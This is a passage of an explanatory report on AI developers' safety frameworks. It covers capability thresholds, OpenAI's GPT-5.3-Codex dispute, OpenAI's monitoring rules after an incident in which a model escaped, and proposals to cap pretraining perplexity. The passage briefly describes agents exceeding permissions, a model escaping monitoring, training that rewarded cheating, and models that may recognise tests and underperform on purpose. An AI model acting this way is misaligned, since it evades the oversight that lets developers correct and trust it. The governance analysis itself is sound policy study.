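The other companies in METR's comparison of twelve policies differ just as much. Microsoft's 2025 policy makes "advanced autonomy" a category beside weapons and cyber offence, and Amazon's has a threshold for automated AI research. Magic, which builds coding models, covers both AI research and autonomous replication. Naver and xAI have a broader category for loss of control. xAI judges this partly by how often a model lies under pressure, which measures propensity more than capability. Meta's 2025 framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and the Emirati company G42 covers only biology and cybersecurity.

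| Company | Year | Treatment of general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Autonomy and persuasion are risk categories |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Self-improvement is a risk category, long-range autonomy worsens the cyber category, and persuasion is absent |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Autonomy is a risk category |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Levels cover evading human control and, from September, manipulation |
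| Anthropic | 2023 | Signs of self-replication can raise the required safety level |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Autonomy triggers further testing, and AI research has thresholds |
| Anthropic | 2026 | AI research has a threshold |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Advanced autonomy is a risk category |
| Amazon | 2025 | Automated AI research is a risk category |
| Meta | 2025 | Autonomy has no category |

Developers set thresholds for AI research more often than for any other general ability, partly because they can conveniently observe it in their own offices. None of these policies has a category for troubleshooting or planning. Developers test these abilities only as part of other tests. For example, OpenAI includes laboratory troubleshooting in its biological tests.

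A company may still test a capability that is missing from the table, since a test of a whole cyberattack also tests the planning it requires. But the company would probably miss a general skill that became dangerous through a route its domain tests don't cover, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up while working on tasks unrelated to hacking.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity because the company couldn't rule that level out. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. On OpenAI's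 reading, the requirement therefore depended on an ability that nobody has agreed how to measure. The dispute mattered legally because California's new law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

The wording offers some support for both sides. OpenAI's table of thresholds has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. In the risk column, a model that combines long-range autonomy with the ability to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment at the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy. The critics read this requirement as written, while OpenAI read it in light of the risk it addresses.

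OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that stops every few minutes for instructions is unlikely to sabotage its developer, even if it is good at finding software flaws. There was also some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability to work for long without instructions, since it solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

OpenAI applied inconsistent standards of proof to the two abilities. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because the model hadn't shown it. If its experts had thought each ability 30% likely, OpenAI would have counted the cyber capability as present and the autonomy as absent, despite equally strong evidence for both.

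The two definitions also overlap. One way a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity is by automating whole operations, and OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. A developer that can't rule out that kind of automation will find it hard to rule out long-range autonomy. The other way to qualify as High, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, doesn't raise this problem, because a person could still direct the attack.

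A misalignment safeguards report could have dealt with the disagreement. OpenAI says such a report can claim "lack of autonomous capability", as well as good alignment, effective oversight and restricted access. If the critics were right that the requirement applied, OpenAI could still have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, but it would have had to set out the evidence and its limits. OpenAI instead took that judgement to mean that the requirement never applied. Outsiders had little to check the judgement against, because autonomy was a Research Category with no threshold or settled test.

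OpenAI has since designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, and that document's cybersecurity tiers don't include the disputed requirement. But OpenAI also says there that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing thresholds when it couldn't rule out that they had. If it had applied the same standard to long-range autonomy, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have had the opposite outcome.

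### OpenAI's promised revision

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. The Next Web called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

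OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its framework by the start of December. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It was still using the 2025 levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised hacking model as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first.

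The existing framework had an effect at that level. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. Some of Astra's work remained on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. A finding about long-range autonomy could not have had such a direct consequence, because OpenAI has never defined a Critical level for it.

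OpenAI now uses a model's general capability to decide when monitoring is required. It must monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the subject of the task. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

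This rule addresses a weakness that the incident exposed. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and that monitoring did not cover the model that escaped. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. With a trigger based on a model's general capability, nobody has to foresee which task will go wrong, but someone must still judge correctly whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

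Who makes such judgements is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other changes concern propensity. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the system cards for GPT-6.2 cover tests of whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The last behaviour closely resembles what happened on the message board. A framework that tracked only capability would not cover the results of these tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

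The company's most recent proposal would make general capability the main trigger. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want shared industry standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI proposes that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

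*Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token in the text, and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity is useful because a developer can compute it during training, before the model has learned to use tools or anyone has built a test for a particular danger. But Pachocki concedes that values are hard to compare between companies, and that they don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter a great deal for autonomy. Burnell and colleagues' analysis also found that next-word prediction and reasoning were partly separate factors. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ widely in how long they can work unsupervised. OpenAI's published figures also come from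 its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

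## Should assessors test general capabilities, domain-specific tasks or both?

Assessors need both kinds of test. A low general score can make many dangers unlikely at once, but a high one doesn't show which danger is real. Most assessors therefore use general tests to find the models that need expensive domain-specific testing. General tests would have a larger role if the industry adopted a limit based on perplexity, because a general measure would then help determine how far developers may go.

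### The case for general tests

General tests are cheap because a computer can quickly mark a set of mathematics or science questions. The scores also bear on every threat model, whereas Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and covered only part of one threat. But general tests no longer distinguish between leading models once they all score near the top. The Frontier Model Forum says developers then usually write harder versions or find new tasks, and have to check that the questions haven't leaked into training data. Even so, replacing a benchmark costs far less than running a laboratory trial for each new model.

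Assessors can also publish general tests, because questions on subjects such as mathematics do not teach anyone to build a weapon. Outsiders can then check a developer's scores. This advantage comes mainly from the questions being harmless, so some domain-specific tests have it too. ProtocolQA, for instance, uses ordinary laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Forecasting is a stronger reason. Average scores tend to rise fairly predictably with training compute, so a developer can estimate a model's general level before paying to train it. But the developer can't tell from that estimate which abilities the model will have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear as its models got better at predicting text.

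General tests might also warn of harms that nobody has modelled. The Forum says that broad knowledge tests can pick up jumps in performance that specialised ones miss. A general score could have shown OpenAI that its new model was more capable than those its monitoring was designed for, even though it wouldn't have predicted the message board that the company's agents set up.

### The case against general tests

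Some dangerous models have few general skills. A biological design tool, such as one that proposes new proteins with chosen properties, may not be able to read English. It would fail every general test but could still help an expert develop a novel weapon.

Assessors can partly address this problem by asking what data the developer used, but that works only if the developer answers honestly. It also doesn't cover combinations of systems. A general agent could operate a design tool that somebody else built, and the two together might be more dangerous than separate tests would suggest. Testers would have to test the agent with access to the tool to find out.

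Neither general nor domain-specific tests measure intent or access to materials, so this is not a reason to prefer one over the other. A virology test, for example, doesn't show whether a supplier would sell to a novice or how many groups would attempt an attack. Analysts have to get that information from other sources, such as records of past attempts.

The objection about usefulness matters more, because customers pay for troubleshooting, planning and programming. A developer can train a model to refuse certain virology questions without limiting its other abilities, but a limit on troubleshooting would hinder hospital technicians as well as attackers.

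The objection is weak when a high score only leads to more testing, since customers then lose some time at most, but it is serious when a high score stops development. Supporters of stopping development at a high score can reply that, for some threats, the general skill is itself the hazard. If the worry is that people will lose control of a system much more capable than they are, it won't help if the system refuses questions about viruses.

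### METR's template for less advanced developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* combines the two kinds of test in a draft policy for companies well behind the leaders. The company treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk, without further testing, if it meets all of these conditions:

- It scores below a set level on every general benchmark. METR's examples cover factual questions, mathematics and programming.
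- It scores below a set level on every cheap hazard benchmark, such as ProtocolQA for biology or a test of finding software flaws.
- The company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the hazard levels blank but advises companies to set them well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On ProtocolQA, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%.

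A model that exceeds any one level goes on to full assessment, so the rule is cautious but produces false alarms. If a harmless model had an independent 10% chance of exceeding each of six levels, it would have a 47% chance of exceeding at least one. In practice, the general factor makes the scores correlate, which reduces false alarms but also means that each test adds less protection than it seems to.

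The levels are fixed to early 2024, and many ordinary models would probably exceed them now. As the frontier advances, a company should raise them only if full assessments have shown that the newer reference models lack the hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it would be clearing a model merely because other companies' models are more dangerous.

The outcome of the full assessment depends on domain-specific tasks. Assessors look for a task that any model with the hazardous capability could almost certainly do. They then try as hard to get the model to do it as a criminal with its weights might, including by training it further on harmful tasks and running several agents together. If the model still fails, they have strong evidence that it lacks the capability. Success doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the company must then add safeguards or halt development unless other evidence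 rules out the capability.

METR acknowledges that the template focuses on early screening and that its measures for hazardous models may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

### An invented example of two-stage screening

Suppose a regulator has 40 models, 10 of which are hazardous. Fully assessing every model would identify all 10 but would be expensive, so the regulator gives every model a general test first. The test flags 15 models, including 9 of the hazardous ones, and only those 15 get a full assessment. The regulator avoids 25 full assessments but misses one hazardous model. Among the models it clears after the general test, 4% are hazardous, compared with 25% of the original 40.

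Now suppose that four of the ten hazardous models are biological design tools, which the general test can't detect. It again misses one of the other six. It still flags six harmless models, so it flags 11 and clears 29. Five of those 29 (17%) are hazardous.

| Screening method | Full assessments | Assessments saved | Hazardous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test, no narrow models | 15 | 25 | 1 |
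| General test, four narrow models | 11 | 29 | 5 |
| General test and a question about training data, four narrow models | 18 | 22 | 1 |

With the narrow models included, the general test appears to save more money because fewer models go on to full assessment. A regulator that tracked only its costs would think the screening had improved. It would discover the error only by fully assessing a random sample of the models it had cleared.

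The last row adds METR's condition about biological data. With this condition, the regulator pays for full assessments of seven more models, all trained on biological data. These include three harmless models and all four design tools, which are hazardous and are now caught.

If there are no narrow models, screening is worthwhile for the regulator when the expected harm from missing a hazardous model is less than the cost of 25 full assessments. If there are narrow models and the screening doesn't include a question about training data, the break-even point falls to about six assessments. Adding the question raises it to 22.

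These figures assume that a full assessment is always correct. If full assessments also miss some hazardous models, a regulator with a fixed budget has another reason to screen, because it can spend the savings on testing the flagged models more thoroughly.

### Clearing a model by comparison

A developer can also avoid a full assessment by using a relative capability assessment to show that its new model is clearly weaker than one that was safe without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second route, in which the new model is about as capable as one that was safe with specific safeguards, and the developer gives it similar safeguards.

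The second route doesn't work if the developer plans to publish the weights. A hosted model may be safe because filters block dangerous requests and the company can close accounts, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Assessors therefore need to compare an open model with one that was safe without any safeguards.

Small gains can also add up. If a developer fully assesses one model and each of the next ten scores two points higher than the one before, every model looks close to its predecessor, but the tenth is 20 points above the one that was fully assessed. Developers can catch this by comparing each new model with the fully assessed one.

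A better model can also score lower by chance. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get about half of them right. If the new model is really five points better and the chance errors are independent, it will still score lower about 22% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this falls to about 1%. Short tests are therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model is weaker. The Forum recommends repeated runs with varied prompts.

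Comparison with a stronger model suits models well behind the frontier. For more capable ones, the Forum suggests testing whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, and simulating the threat if no clear bottleneck remains. It says developers may also run these tests in parallel or in another order. Assessors can't use comparison to clear the most capable model, because no stronger one exists.

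### Triggers based on training compute

Some rules don't wait for test results. They depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

*Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.*

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so falls under its rules on systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and using 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does, using other criteria such as how many businesses use it.

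A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on purpose. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, well below the EU's threshold.

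Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Several capable models may therefore fall below the threshold, although Anthropic's releases include small models and Kaplan may not count compute exactly the way the law does.

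Lawmakers can set lower compute thresholds for narrow models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. This could cover some of the biological design tools that a general test misses. But someone has to foresee which kinds of data need a lower threshold, and part of the appeal of a general trigger is that it avoids the need for such predictions.

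METR's template requires a company to repeat the full assessment once a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the methods quadruples it. The template also requires a new assessment at least every six months, because developers can improve a model after its main training without using much more compute. Six months is a long interval at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in that time.

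### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI wants a measure that tracks ability more directly than compute does. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity and other evaluations would define the first capability limit. At that limit, developers' proof of adequate safeguards should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

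Pachocki had made the technical case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, then use other methods to bring out particular skills. He argues that pretraining creates most of the intelligence and the later methods mainly draw on it. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to work out what the program is for, so better prediction requires broader understanding.

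OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the model's average error in predicting each token. Assuming natural logarithms, these values convert into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
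| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These gains look small, but they apply to every token of a long text. Pachocki adds that perplexity has stayed useful for longer than individual benchmarks, since GPT-4 had nearly saturated those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He fears that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people can improve monitoring. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

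The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, but no value of perplexity corresponds to human intelligence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a particular set of text, which for OpenAI is the company's own code. OpenAI's stated aim is to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, so the other evaluations would have to compare AI with people.

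Equal drops in perplexity also don't mean equal gains in ability. Some text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and Pachocki says nobody knows where it is. If log-perplexity can't go below 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. Evenly spaced limits would therefore permit larger and larger gains in capability.

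The proposal is also far from complete. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

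### Can companies compare their scores?

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total error of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.57. Only the second would be past the range that worries Pachocki, although neither model is better.

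Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead:

*Bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).*

Both models in the example then score 0.29. Suleyman has also shown that companies can compare models directly. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. thezvi quotes Suleyman's statement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and thinks companies should publish their scores even before outsiders can compare them, because each company's trend is already informative.

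Toby Ord objected that recent models were trained on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests that the choice of test text makes little difference. The main result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

### How much would a limit miss?

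A limit on perplexity wouldn't restrict gains from later training, which can be very large. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-4 agents often got stuck repeating failed actions, while GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded every time in Irregular's simulated network attacks. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly three years of progress, including most of the gain in hacking ability.

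Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which IT之家 lists:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
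| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated this gap for open-weight reasoning models. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier. If the result holds for closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would then have taken up to about 25 months instead of 13.

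Ivanov doubts that the result would fully carry over if pretraining were limited. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller. But later training may stop producing gains without better pretrained models to build on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

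According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The Hugging Face incident supports his concern, since OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. Kaplan also cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This evidence is weaker because it covers only four models, and larger models may behave better in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

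### Gaming and stored-up progress

Companies could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A subtler version might escape notice. Suppose a company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.75, and the company makes it ten times less confident about the correct token in 5% of cases, all involving trivial matters such as spacing. This adds 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, which raises the score to 0.87 and makes the model look about as good as GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues say that auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability. They think auditors would probably notice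 flagrant cases but would find it hard to classify some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Under a limit, companies could also keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't yet use. These could produce a sudden leap if the limit ended or one company broke it, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at any time. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict pretraining research as well. They still favour OpenAI's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work.

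Besides perplexity, Kaplan would measure general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies and having each company wait before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on it.

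Using several measures makes cheating harder because they have different weaknesses. A company can distort its perplexity figures, while a finished model might recognise a capability test and underperform on purpose. If a model looks weak in pretraining but scores far above models with similar perplexity on capability tests, auditors would have a reason to inspect its training. This comparison alone wouldn't expose a model that looked weak on both measures, so auditors would still need to see the training records and try to elicit the model's capabilities themselves.
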